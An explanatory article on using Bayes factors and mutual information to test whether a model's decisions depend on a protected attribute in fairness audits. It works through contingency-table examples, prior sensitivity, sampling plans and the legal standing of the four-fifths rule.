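# Bayesian Tests of Dependence and Mutual Information in Fairness Audits

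## What does it mean for a model's decisions to depend on a protected attribute?

A fairness audit of a machine-learning model checks whether the model's decisions differ between groups of people, such as men and women, in ways that the law or the audit forbids. The characteristic that defines the groups is the protected attribute. The model might screen job applicants, approve loans or flag benefit claims for investigation. Often the auditor cannot inspect the model itself and works from a log, with one row per person giving the decision and the person's group. The auditor can use the log to calculate how probable it is that decisions and the attribute are related at all, or to estimate how strongly they are related. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is one measure of that strength. The probability of a relationship can be high when its estimated strength is low, and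 vice versa.

### The log as a table of counts

Take a model that screens job applicants. Write D for its decision, with D = 1 for an invitation to interview and D = 0 for a rejection. Write A for the protected attribute, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women. However long the log is, everything in it about D and A fits into four counts. Suppose there are 200 applicants:

| | Invited (D = 1) | Rejected (D = 0) | Total |
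|---|---|---|---|
| Men (A = 0) | n₀₁ = 60 | n₀₀ = 40 | n₀ = 100 |
| Women (A = 1) | n₁₁ = 40 | n₁₀ = 60 | n₁ = 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | n = 200 |

The first subscript stands for the attribute and the second for the decision. A group's selection rate is its share of favourable decisions, which is n₀₁/n₀ = 0.60 for men and n₁₁/n₁ = 0.40 for women. The selection-rate gap is the difference between these rates, here 20 percentage points.

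D and A are independent if every group has the same distribution of decisions, and dependent if the distributions differ even slightly. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, independence means P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1), where the bar means "given". Equivalently, the probability of any combination of attribute and decision is the product of the two separate probabilities: P(A = a, D = d) = P(A = a) × P(D = d). Half of these applicants are women and half of all applicants were invited, so under independence each of the four combinations would contain about a quarter of the total, or 50 people.

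Dependence also makes the protected attribute easier to guess. In this example, someone who knows only that an applicant got an invitation, and guesses that the applicant is a man, will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% under independence. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) bases its account of auditing on this idea. The auditor trains a second model to recover the protected attribute from the first model's outputs.

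### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for unequal selection rates in US employment law comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure works against a group (EEOC, 2024). In the example, four-fifths of the men's rate is 0.48, so the women's rate of 0.40 falls short. San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example* has the same two rates with the sexes reversed (40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women selected), so the men's rate falls short.

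The four-fifths rule compares the ratio of two groups' selection rates, not the difference between them. Rates of 5% and 3.5% fail the rule although they differ by only 1.5 percentage points, while rates of 90% and 73% pass with a difference of 17 points. Passing also doesn't establish that decisions are independent of the protected attribute, since rates of 50% and 45% pass despite being unequal.

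The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people were counted. Three invitations among five men and two among five women give the same ratio as the table above, and one more invitation to a woman would remove the gap. Under the EEOC text, a large difference may not amount to adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller difference may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider data from a longer period or results from the same procedure elsewhere.

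The legal standing of the Guidelines is now in doubt. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027 (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the Guidelines, still contains provisions on disparate impact, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can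 enforce. An auditor can still use the four-fifths ratio as a tolerance, but should not assume that passing it establishes compliance with the law.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Independence of D and A is called demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) define it this way in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, but argue against it as a standard of fairness. An employer could satisfy it by selecting qualified men and unqualified women, as long as it selected the same percentage of each sex. This need not be deliberate, since a model with little training data on women may be bad at telling which of them are qualified. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If a larger share of male applicants than female applicants would do the job well, a model that selected exactly those who would do it well would violate the criterion.

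Their alternative, equalised odds, is independence among people with the same true outcome. Write Y = 1 for applicants who would do the job well and Y = 0 for the rest. Equalised odds holds if men and women with Y = 1 have the same selection rate, and men and women with Y = 0 do too. (If only the equality for Y = 1 holds, the criterion is equal opportunity.) The same 200 applicants could divide up like this:

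| | Invited, of those with Y = 1 | Invited, of those with Y = 0 | Invited, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 |
| Women | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 40 of 100 |

Here equalised odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails by 20 points. The whole gap comes from the different numbers of men and women with Y = 1.

Both criteria are statements of independence, so the auditor can use the same statistics for either, applying them to the whole table for demographic parity and to each outcome group separately for equalised odds. Equalised odds is harder to test in practice because the auditor needs to know Y. An employer rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, and a manager's rating of those it hired may itself be biased.

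### Three questions in one word

In ordinary speech, "the decisions depend on sex" can be an answer to any of these questions:

- Are decisions and sex associated in the records?
- Are they still associated among people who are comparable in the respects that matter for the decision?
- Would changing a person's sex, and nothing else, have changed the decision?

The four counts are enough to assess association in the records. Comparisons among similar people need more columns, because the association may arise through a legitimate factor. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a system whose output correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which is relevant to the task. Similarly, suppose the columns of the previous table separated applicants with and without a licence that the job requires. Sex and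 invitation would then be associated overall but unrelated among people with the same licence status.

Decisions can also be independent of sex overall but depend on it among people with the same licence status. Suppose the model invites 32 of the 40 men with the licence and 18 of the 60 men without it, along with 48 of the 80 women with the licence and 2 of the 20 women without it. It invites 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women, so demographic parity holds exactly. Yet the women's rate is 20 points lower than the men's both among licence holders (60% against 80%) and among the rest (10% against 30%). Deciding which people are comparable is a matter of judgement, and different choices can reverse an auditor's finding.

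The question about changing a person's sex is causal. It is close to the language of Title VII, which forbids employers to discriminate "because of" a protected trait. The Office of Legal Counsel ties those words to but-for causation, meaning that the decision would have been different without the trait. An auditor cannot answer this question from a log. One employer's model might deduct points from every woman, while another's does not take sex as an input and checks only for a licence that more men hold. Both could produce the 60-and-40 table. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can yield the same joint distribution of decision, attribute and true outcome, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell such structures apart.

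In statistics, "dependence" means association, which is what mutual information and Bayesian tests of dependence both assess. An auditor who finds an association between a model's decisions and a protected attribute may still know little about its cause.

### Models that never see the attribute

Excluding sex or race from a model's inputs does not establish that its decisions are independent of them, although the exclusion is easy to verify and is a common defence. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* give the example of ZIP code. Where ZIP code correlates with both race and the outcome, a model without a race column can still make predictions that differ by race. Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where other features can be used to predict the protected attribute.

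The mechanism is simple to write down. If X stands for the model's inputs, and A is not one of them, then a group's selection rate is

P(D = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ P(D = 1 | X = x) × P(X = x | A = a).

The sum runs over all possible inputs. The first factor is set by the model and is the same for every group. The second is the share of group a in the population that has those inputs. Suppose the model invites everyone without a long career break and rejects everyone with one. If 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women have had no such break, the model produces the table of counts at the start, even though career breaks are its only source of information about sex.

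A model can take group membership into account and still make decisions that are independent of it. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel and the selection rates are equal. To detect this, an auditor needs both the decisions and information about how the model reached them, such as estimates of how much each feature contributed.

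### Evidence from a finite log

The gap in the log of 200 applicants is 20 points, and an auditor who cares only about those 200 people has nothing left to infer. Usually, though, the auditor wants to know how the model will generally treat future applicants from the same population. The observed gap may then be due to chance, because two groups with identical long-run rates will almost never have identical rates in a log. Ferrara objects to audits that compare a single number with a fixed threshold, because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara proposes hypothesis testing instead, with Bayesian methods for the small groups.

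A Bayesian test compares two hypotheses, here independence and dependence. Suppose the auditor knows from years of records that the model invites 60% of men, but has data on only ten women, four of whom got an invitation. Under independence, the long-run rate for women is also 60%. Dependence could mean any other rate, but we assume 40% to keep the arithmetic short.

The *prior* is the probability the auditor gives each hypothesis before seeing the data on the ten women, say one half each. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The probability of exactly four invitations out of ten is about 0.11 at a rate of 60%, and about 0.25 at a rate of 40%. Dividing the likelihood under dependence by the likelihood under independence gives the *Bayes factor*, R = 2.25. The data are 2.25 times as probable if there is dependence. The *posterior* is the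 probability of a hypothesis after taking the data into account, and the rule for getting it is

posterior odds = R × prior odds.

With even prior odds, the posterior odds of dependence are 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. An auditor who started with odds of 1 to 9 would end with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. The data multiply the odds by 2.25 in both cases, so the results differ only because the prior odds do. In a real audit there is no single alternative rate, so the calculation averages over the rates that dependence would allow.

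The more familiar tool is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if independence holds. For the ten women, the probability of four or fewer invitations at a rate of 60% is about 0.17. The probability that independence is true is 0.31 for the auditor with even prior odds and 0.80 for the sceptical one. People often mistake the p-value for this second probability, which cannot be calculated without a prior and an alternative hypothesis.

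The p-value's main attraction is that it requires neither of these. An auditor who raises an alarm only when p is below 0.05 will flag at most about 5% of the models whose decisions are independent of sex, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But a high p-value is poor evidence of independence, since a small sample will often produce one even when dependence is strong. A Bayes factor can provide evidence for independence. If six of the ten women had got an invitation, R would be 0.44, and the posterior probability of dependence would fall from one half to 0.31.

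None of these numbers measures the size of a gap. If four of ten women receive invitations, compared with 60% of men, the gap is 20 points, but there is only weak evidence that it is real. Selection rates of 51% for 500,000 men and 50% for 500,000 women would leave almost no doubt that dependence exists, even though the gap is one point. Estimates of size are also uncertain. For instance, *The role of Bayesian uncertainty in assessing the fairness of machine learning*, by Panero, Wit and Scutari, measures the share of the variation in a model's predictions that sensitive attributes account for, and gives a posterior distribution for that share.

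Diaz and colleagues describe the auditor's job as both determining whether a model's predictions and the protected variable are dependent and estimating how strongly. An audit needs to treat these as separate questions. The posterior probability of dependence addresses whether dependence exists. Measuring its strength requires a quantity such as mutual information, which is zero exactly when the predictions and the protected variable are independent.

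## How is the posterior probability of dependence calculated?

For a table of counts, the likelihood averaged over all the rates that dependence would allow has an exact formula that uses only factorials (5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The formula covers decisions that fall into categories, such as invited and rejected, but numerical scores require other methods.

### Why exact independence needs its own share of the prior

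*Bayesian Inference* (2010) avoids a prior probability of zero for exact independence by giving both hypotheses positive weight. The auditor puts some of the prior probability, say one half, on exact independence and spreads the rest over the ways in which decisions could depend on sex. If the auditor instead spread all of it smoothly over every possible gap between men's and women's selection rates, a gap of exactly zero would have a prior probability of zero, because the probability of a range of gaps shrinks to zero as the range narrows to a single value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability of independence would stay at zero however much evidence supported it, as *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (2026) notes for exact hypotheses in general.

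Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the idea of giving an exact law its own prior probability to papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. They also describe a 1932 example by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. Two primrose genes lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12, in which case exactly half of the offspring should be "cross-overs", which combine the traits in a new way. If the genes lie on the same chromosome, the share could be anything below a half. Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings were cross-overs, which lowers the probability that the share is exactly one half from 0.92 to 0.028. Jeffreys later built a general theory of significance tests that gives the exact hypothesis half of the prior probability, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*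 (2008) explains.

One objection is that exact hypotheses are artificial. *Bayesian Inference* asks how often anyone could distinguish a value of 0 from 0.0001. The objection applies to screening models too, because if any input is slightly more common in one sex, the long-run selection rates will almost certainly differ by some tiny amount. But exact independence can still approximate all the gaps that are too small to detect in the log. With 200 applicants, a gap of zero and a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point predict practically the same counts. The approximation gets worse as the log grows, because a gap that nobody would care about can be detected in a large enough log.

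### From four counts to a probability

In the earlier example of 200 applicants, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women were invited. As before, n₀₁ and n₀₀ are the numbers of men invited and rejected, n₁₁ and n₁₀ are the same for women, and n₀ and n₁ are the total numbers of men and women. The total number invited is m₁ and the total rejected is m₀, both 100 here.

Under independence, two unknown numbers determine everything: the probability w that an applicant is a woman and the probability s that an applicant gets an invitation. If we knew them, the probability of the table would be

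P(table | w, s) = M × (1 − w)^n₀ × w^n₁ × s^m₁ × (1 − s)^m₀.

M is the number of different orders in which the applicants could have arrived and still produced this table. It will cancel out.

We don't know w or s, so we give each a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally probable, and average over them. The average of w^a × (1 − w)^b over all values of w is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Using this once for w and once for s gives

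P(table | independence) = M × [n₀! n₁! / (n + 1)!] × [m₀! m₁! / (n + 1)!].

Under dependence, each of the four cells has its own probability, and the only constraint is that the four add up to 1. A uniform prior over all such combinations gives

P(table | dependence) = M × 3! × n₀₁! n₀₀! n₁₁! n₁₀! / (n + 3)!.

The Bayes factor is this probability divided by the one for independence:

R = 6 × [(n + 1)!]² / (n + 3)! × (n₀₁! n₀₀! n₁₁! n₁₀!) / (n₀! n₁! m₀! m₁!).

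For the 200 applicants, R is 14.1. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of dependence is R/(1 + R) = 14.1/15.1, or 0.93. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the posterior probability is 0.61.

The 14.1 is the ratio of the two likelihoods. M is n! divided by the factorials of the four cells, so those factorials cancel in the likelihood under dependence, leaving 6/[(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)], which doesn't depend on the individual cell counts. Under the uniform prior, dependence therefore gives the same probability to each of the 1,373,701 tables that 200 people could produce. Independence concentrates probability on tables with similar selection rates. It gives the 60-and-40 table a probability of about 1 in 19.4 million, which is 14.1 times smaller than the 1 in 1,373,701 under dependence.

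The same steps work for more groups or more kinds of decision. With g groups and k kinds of decision,

R = [(gk − 1)! / ((g − 1)! (k − 1)!)] × [(n + g − 1)! (n + k − 1)! / (n + gk − 1)!] × C,

where C is the product of the factorials of all the cells, divided by the factorials of all the row and column totals. In large logs, the main term in the logarithm of R is the sample size times the estimated mutual information.

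Setting every cell to zero is an easy check on any version of the formula, because the Bayes factor must be 1 when there are no data. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* gives a formula for the inverse ratio under this prior, but it fails the check because a 3! is on the wrong side of the fraction. This error makes the evidence for independence 36 times too strong. An auditor who copied the formula would get R = 0.39 for the 60-and-40 table and conclude that the data favoured independence.

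### Equal selection rates are modest evidence of independence

Now suppose the model had invited 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women. The observed gap is zero, so no table with the same totals could fit independence better. R is 0.26, and with even prior odds the posterior probability of dependence is 0.21, down from 0.5.

The evidence isn't stronger because a model with unequal long-run rates could easily have produced this table too. Under independence, the table has a probability of about 1 in 359,000, much higher than that of the 60-and-40 table. Under dependence, its probability is 1 in 1,373,701, so the data favour independence by less than four to one. Small gaps also count as evidence for independence under this prior. If the model had invited 55 men and 45 women, R would be 0.71 and the probability of dependence 0.41, slightly lower than before the auditor saw the data. With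 56 men and 44 women, R would be 1.09, which is close to neutral.

A significance test cannot give the auditor even this modest support, which is a problem if the law requires a significant result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires a "statistically significant" audit. If that means rejecting a hypothesis of compliance, a compliant model could never get such an audit, however much data its owner supplied.

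### How the auditor collected the data

The formula for R assumes that the auditor fixed the total number of records but not how many would be men or women, or invited or rejected. Other audits work differently. In 1974 the statisticians Gunel and Dickey published Bayes factors for four sampling plans, which Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables*, translated into simpler notation and added to standard software. With default priors, the two example tables give these results:

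| Sampling plan | Fixed in advance | R for 60 and 40 (posterior) | R for 50 and 50 (posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Nothing | 18.7 (0.95) | 0.35 (0.26) |
| Joint multinomial | Total number of records | 14.1 (0.93) | 0.26 (0.21) |
| Independent multinomial | Size of each group | 9.4 (0.90) | 0.18 (0.15) |
| Hypergeometric | Group sizes and numbers of each decision | 4.7 (0.83) | 0.09 (0.08) |

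The Poisson plan fits a log of all the model's decisions in a period such as March, because nobody chose the number of applicants. The joint multinomial plan fits a random sample of, say, 200 records from a longer log. The independent multinomial plan fits if the auditor draws 100 men and 100 women, or submits 100 test applications under men's names and 100 under women's. The hypergeometric plan is rare in practice, but it could apply if the auditor submitted 100 applications for each sex to a model that always invites the top 100.

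When the group sizes are fixed, the calculation can be done by hand. Under dependence, the men's and women's selection rates have separate uniform priors, so any number of invitations from 0 to 100 is equally probable for each group. The probability of inviting 60 men and 40 women is then 1/101 × 1/101, or 1 in 10,201. Under independence, both groups share one unknown rate, and averaging over a uniform prior on that rate gives a probability of about 1 in 96,300. The result is therefore about 9.4 times as probable under dependence as under independence.

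The data are the same in every row of the table, and so are the 20-point gap and the question, yet R for 60 and 40 ranges from 4.7 to 18.7. In the descriptive scale that Jamil and colleagues use, 14.1 is "strong" evidence and 9.4 only "moderate". The difference between those two rows comes entirely from the group sizes. When the auditor has not fixed them, each hypothesis also makes a prediction about how many women the log will contain. Under the default priors, dependence makes evenly sized groups somewhat more probable than independence does. The joint multinomial R is the independent multinomial R multiplied by

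6(n₀ + 1)(n₁ + 1) / [(n + 2)(n + 3)],

which is 1.49 for two groups of 100.

This factor is hard to justify in an audit, since the share of women among applicants has no bearing on whether the model treats men and women alike. The factor can also fall below 1. With 1,800 men and 200 women it is 0.54, so it nearly halves the evidence for dependence. The 60-and-40 example fits the report by Jamil and colleagues that the evidence for dependence falls as the sampling plan fixes more of the table. By their own ratios, however, the independent multinomial version gives more evidence for dependence than the joint version in a large log when one group makes up less than about 21% of it. There is therefore a case for using the independent multinomial version even on an ordinary decision log, treating the group sizes as given and testing only the selection rates.

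More data will not make the four results agree. Jamil and colleagues multiplied every count in a small table (3, 3, 2 and 5) by factors of up to 30. At ten times the original size, R was 3.04 under the hypergeometric plan and 9.19 under the Poisson plan. The ratio between them, about three, hardly changes as the table grows further. This difference matters less in a large log, where R is often so far from 1 that a factor of three does not change the conclusion.

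All these defaults use uniform priors. Other reasonable priors can give very different answers, as *A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021) found for two popular Bayesian tests that compare two rates.

### Testing in one direction

The tests so far count a gap in either direction as dependence. An auditor may have a narrower hypothesis, for instance that the model selects women at a lower rate than men. To test such a hypothesis with fixed group sizes, Jamil and colleagues multiply R by twice the posterior probability, assuming dependence, that the gap lies in the suspected direction. For the 60-and-40 table that probability is about 0.998, so R rises from 9.4 to about 18.8.

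The adjustment can at most double R. The auditor should choose the direction before looking at the data, because choosing it afterwards would nearly double the apparent evidence whenever the observed gap is large.

### The test on a policy for jobseekers

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) used the independent multinomial version as one of its measures of fairness. The researchers studied algorithms that assign unemployed people in Switzerland to programmes such as computer courses and vocational training, and tested whether the assignments depended on sex and nationality. After exclusions, their evaluation data covered 11,860 people in four groups: Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women. They reported the logarithm of R, a p-value and Cramér's V, which measures the strength of association on a scale from 0 to 1.

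An algorithm that gave everyone the programme with the highest predicted benefit had a log R of 117, which is overwhelming evidence of dependence, although the association was weak (V = 0.097). Adjusting the predictions to weaken their link with sex and nationality reduced V to 0.028 and log R to −27. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of dependence was then about two in a trillion. Yet the p-value was 0.001, so a conventional test would have rejected independence.

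The near-certainty of independence is doubtful because Bearth and colleagues adjusted the predictions for each programme separately. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee independence when the algorithm uses the predictions together, so some small dependence probably remained. Under the uniform prior, large differences between groups are likely if there is any dependence at all, so very small differences strongly favour independence. An auditor could reasonably read the result as strong evidence against large differences between the groups, but not as proof that the assignments were exactly independent of sex and nationality.

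The paper also lists a log R of minus infinity for a policy that sends everyone to a computer course. Such a policy cannot depend on sex or nationality, so certainty is appropriate, but it comes from knowing the rule. Counts alone could not justify it, because the formula gives a positive R for any finite table.

### Stopping when the evidence looks sufficient

An auditor with access to a live system might add records until R passes some threshold. Jamil and colleagues list the freedom to monitor results this way without correction as an advantage of Bayes factors. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) urges more caution, partly because the Gunel and Dickey priors depend on the sampling plan. An auditor who stops at a threshold for R has not followed any of the four plans exactly.

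*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) develops tests that limit the risk of false alarms no matter when the auditor stops collecting data. The tests use statistics called E-variables, whose average value is at most 1 if independence holds, whatever selection rate the groups share. The paper shows that the Poisson and independent multinomial Bayes factors do not meet this condition.

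An example with one man and one woman shows why. With fixed group sizes, R is 0.75 if both get the same decision and 1.5 if they get different ones. When both have a true selection rate of one half, these two values are equally likely, so R averages 1.125 even though the decisions are independent of sex. An auditor who wants a firm limit on false alarms should either fix the sample size in advance or use a test designed for continuous monitoring.

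### Software

The function *contingencyTableBF*, by Morey and Jamil, is part of the R package BayesFactor. The auditor enters the counts, names one of the four sampling plans and, for the independent multinomial plan, says whether the row or column totals are fixed. The default prior is the uniform one used here. For every plan except the hypergeometric, the function can also draw samples from the posterior distribution under dependence, and the auditor can use these to estimate the size of the gap.

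JASP, a free statistics program with a graphical interface, uses the same function. In the forum thread *Bayesian contingency tables*, a user recalculated JASP's Poisson result for a table with rows (50, 150) and (10, 100), and the two answers, about 96.09, agreed to nine decimal places. Real Statistics' *Bayesian Independence Testing* offers Excel worksheet functions for these tests. Code that implements the formula directly should add logarithms of factorials instead of multiplying the factorials, because 171! is too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

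An auditor who has already fitted a model with a smooth prior on the gap can calculate the Bayes factor R from that model, even though it gives exact independence a probability of zero. The Savage–Dickey density ratio, which *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* uses, gives R as the prior density at a gap of zero divided by the posterior density there. This requires the common selection rate to have the same prior under independence as it has in the smooth model when the gap is zero. With separate uniform priors on the two rates, the prior density at zero is 1. For the 60-and-40 table, the posterior density at zero is 0.106, so R is 1/0.106 = 9.4, as before. For the 50-and-50 table, it is 5.7, so R is 0.18.

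## How much does the answer depend on the prior?

To set the prior, the auditor judges how probable dependence is before seeing the log, and how large the gap between the groups would be if dependence exists. The first judgement sets the prior odds and does not affect the Bayes factor R, but the second changes R. The second is also easier to overlook because software supplies a default.

### Prior odds

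With only the total number of records fixed, R for the 60-and-40 table is 14.1. An auditor who starts with odds of 9 to 1 for dependence ends at 127 to 1, a probability of 0.99. The earlier results were 0.93 for even odds and 0.61 for odds of 1 to 9. An auditor would finish below one half only by starting with a probability of dependence under 7%. Such a low starting probability is hard to defend for a model that uses career breaks or ZIP codes, though it might suit one that has passed several earlier audits.

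Disagreement about prior odds does little harm as long as the auditor reports R, since readers can multiply it by their own odds.

### How large a gap the prior allows

The uniform prior belongs to a family called Dirichlet distributions, whose members differ in a number a, the concentration. Setting a = 1 gives the uniform prior. Setting a = 10, as Jamil and colleagues explain, is like starting from the uniform prior and adding nine imaginary people to each cell of the table. Higher values pull both groups' rates towards 50%, and so towards each other. With fixed group sizes,

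R = [B(n₀₁ + a, n₀₀ + a) × B(n₁₁ + a, n₁₀ + a) / B(a, a)²] ÷ [B(m₁ + 2a − 1, m₀ + 2a − 1) / B(2a − 1, 2a − 1)],

where B(x, y) = (x − 1)! (y − 1)! / (x + y − 1)! for whole numbers. The table below applies this to the two logs of 200 applicants and to a longer log, in which the model invited 2,600 of 5,000 men (52%) and 2,500 of 5,000 women (50%).

| Concentration a | Average gap if dependence exists | R, 60 and 40 of 100 | R, 50 and 50 of 100 | R, 2,600 and 2,500 of 5,000 |
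|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 9.4 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 17 points | 12.3 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 9 points | 9.6 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 6 points | 5.3 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.4 | 0.95 | 2.2 |

For the 60-and-40 table, the choice of prior hardly matters within a sensible range. R stays between 9.4 and 12.3 as the average gap under the prior falls from 33 points to 9. The version with only the total fixed gives 14.1, 12.9 and 9.7 for a = 1, 5 and 20. Only a very narrow prior weakens the evidence much, because the dependence model then predicts almost the same tables as the independence model.

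For the longer log, however, the more probable hypothesis depends on how large a gap the auditor assumes. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of dependence is 0.16 under the uniform prior and 0.68 under the narrowest one.

### Bartlett's effect

The uniform prior counts against dependence in the longer log because it allows for enormous gaps. The observed gap is 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, so the true gap is probably between 0 and 4 points. If dependence exists, the uniform prior gives only 8% probability to gaps smaller than 4 points in either direction and 92% to larger gaps, most of which could hardly have produced this log. R averages the likelihood over all of these gaps, so the average is low. The likelihood for a gap of exactly zero is also low, but it is higher than this average.

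Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, give a formula for normally distributed data that makes the effect easy to see. Write s for the standard error of the gap, t for the observed gap divided by s, and τ for the standard deviation of the prior on the gap. When τ is much larger than s,

R ≈ (s/τ) × exp(t²/2).

Doubling the width of the prior therefore halves R, whatever the data. For the longer log with a = 50, τ is about 7 points and the formula gives 1.05, close to the exact value of 1.0. R falls to zero as τ grows without limit, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) discusses as Bartlett's paradox. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the name to M. S. Bartlett's 1957 correction to the paper in which Dennis Lindley described a related paradox about sample size.

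An auditor therefore cannot make a test safe by choosing a very vague prior. A vague prior usually does little harm when the auditor is estimating a gap, but in a test it is a strong claim that any dependence would be large. Berger and Delampady conclude that no default width "lets the data speak for itself".

The highest R that a class of priors allows is a more useful limit. Berger and Delampady find it by searching the class for the prior most favourable to the alternative hypothesis. Suppose the auditor accepts any prior that treats both directions alike and never makes a larger gap more probable than a smaller one. For the 60-and-40 table, a normal approximation then puts the highest possible R at about 15, which caps the posterior probability of the alternative at 0.94 with even prior odds. Anyone who claims much stronger evidence from this log must rely on prior odds or on a prior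 outside that class.

### A different kind of prior

Every prior in the table treats the two groups' rates as unrelated, so changing a is not a complete check of how much the answer depends on the prior. An auditor who learns that a model flags 1% of men's benefit claims for investigation would expect a low rate for women too, but under the uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is still equally likely for women.

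*A Puzzle of Proportions* instead recommends putting priors on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p. The average of the two groups' log-odds and the difference between them each get a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A low rate in one group then makes a low rate in the other more probable, and the dependence hypothesis predicts smaller gaps between the groups' rates when those rates are near 0 or 100%.

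The uniform and log-odds priors give roughly similar results when the rates are near 50%. The log-odds prior gives R of about 12 for the 60-and-40 table and 0.27 for the 50-and-50 table. The results differ much more when the rates are near 0% or 100%. If a model flags nobody among 100 men and 100 women, the data favour independence by 51 to 1 under the uniform prior but by only 1.4 to 1 under the log-odds prior.

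The uniform prior and the log-odds prior can favour opposite conclusions. In a large aspirin trial, 26 of 11,034 people on placebo had fatal heart attacks, compared with 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. *A Puzzle of Proportions* reports odds of 19.78 to 1 for equal rates under the uniform prior, and 5.36 to 1 against them under the log-odds prior. In the paper's reanalysis of 39 null results from a medical journal, varying the prior parameter a from 1 to 5 still left substantial evidence for equality where rates were extreme, so a researcher who varied only a would have missed the disagreement between the two priors. An auditor of a fraud detector that flags very few people should use the log-odds prior, or at least report its result alongside that of the uniform prior.

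Bayesian Spectacles' *Concerns About the Default Cauchy Are Often Exaggerated* defends the usual default prior for comparing two averages, arguing that reasonable alternatives have only a modest effect. The effect is also modest for the 60-and-40 table, but it is larger for small gaps in long logs and for rare decisions, and audits often involve one or the other.

### Is exact independence worth testing?

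A more basic objection, raised earlier, is that a real model's decisions are almost never exactly independent of sex. Berger and Delampady accept the point in general and call exactly true hypotheses "rare, and perhaps impossible". They note that even in a test of whether talking to plants makes them grow, small biases in the experiment would usually produce some effect.

Exact independence can hold in some audits. If an auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's stated sex, and the model never reads that field, the gap between the sexes is exactly zero apart from any randomness in the model. For a log of real applicants, though, exact independence can only be an approximation to a negligible gap.

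*Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026) notes that the Bayes factor for a small interval that includes zero approaches the Bayes factor for exactly zero as the interval shrinks. How small the interval must be for the two to be close depends on the standard error. Berger and Delampady calculate that replacing an interval with a single point changes a p-value by at most 10% if the interval extends at most about a sixth to a quarter of a standard error on either side of the point.

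With two equal groups and selection rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√n. An auditor who regards gaps of up to 1 point as negligible can therefore rely on the approximation up to a limit of between 280 and 625 applicants. If only gaps of up to 0.1 points are negligible, the limit is between about 28,000 and 62,000.

An auditor can do the same for R by spreading the prior under "independence" evenly over gaps of up to 1 point. *Bayes factors for peri-null hypotheses* (2022) studies such narrow priors as a response to the objection. In the log with 60 and 40 invitations, the change lowers R only from 9.4 to 9.2. In the log of 10,000 applicants, the odds in favour of the narrow hypothesis rise from about 5:1 to nearly 8:1.

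With a million applicants, the approximation fails. Suppose the model invites 50.5% of 500,000 men and 50.0% of 500,000 women. R is about 670 against exact independence. Against the narrow hypothesis of a gap of up to 1 point, R is 1/50, so the same data favour that hypothesis by 50 to 1. Both results are correct because they answer different questions, and the auditor can be nearly certain both that some gap exists and that it is below 1 point.

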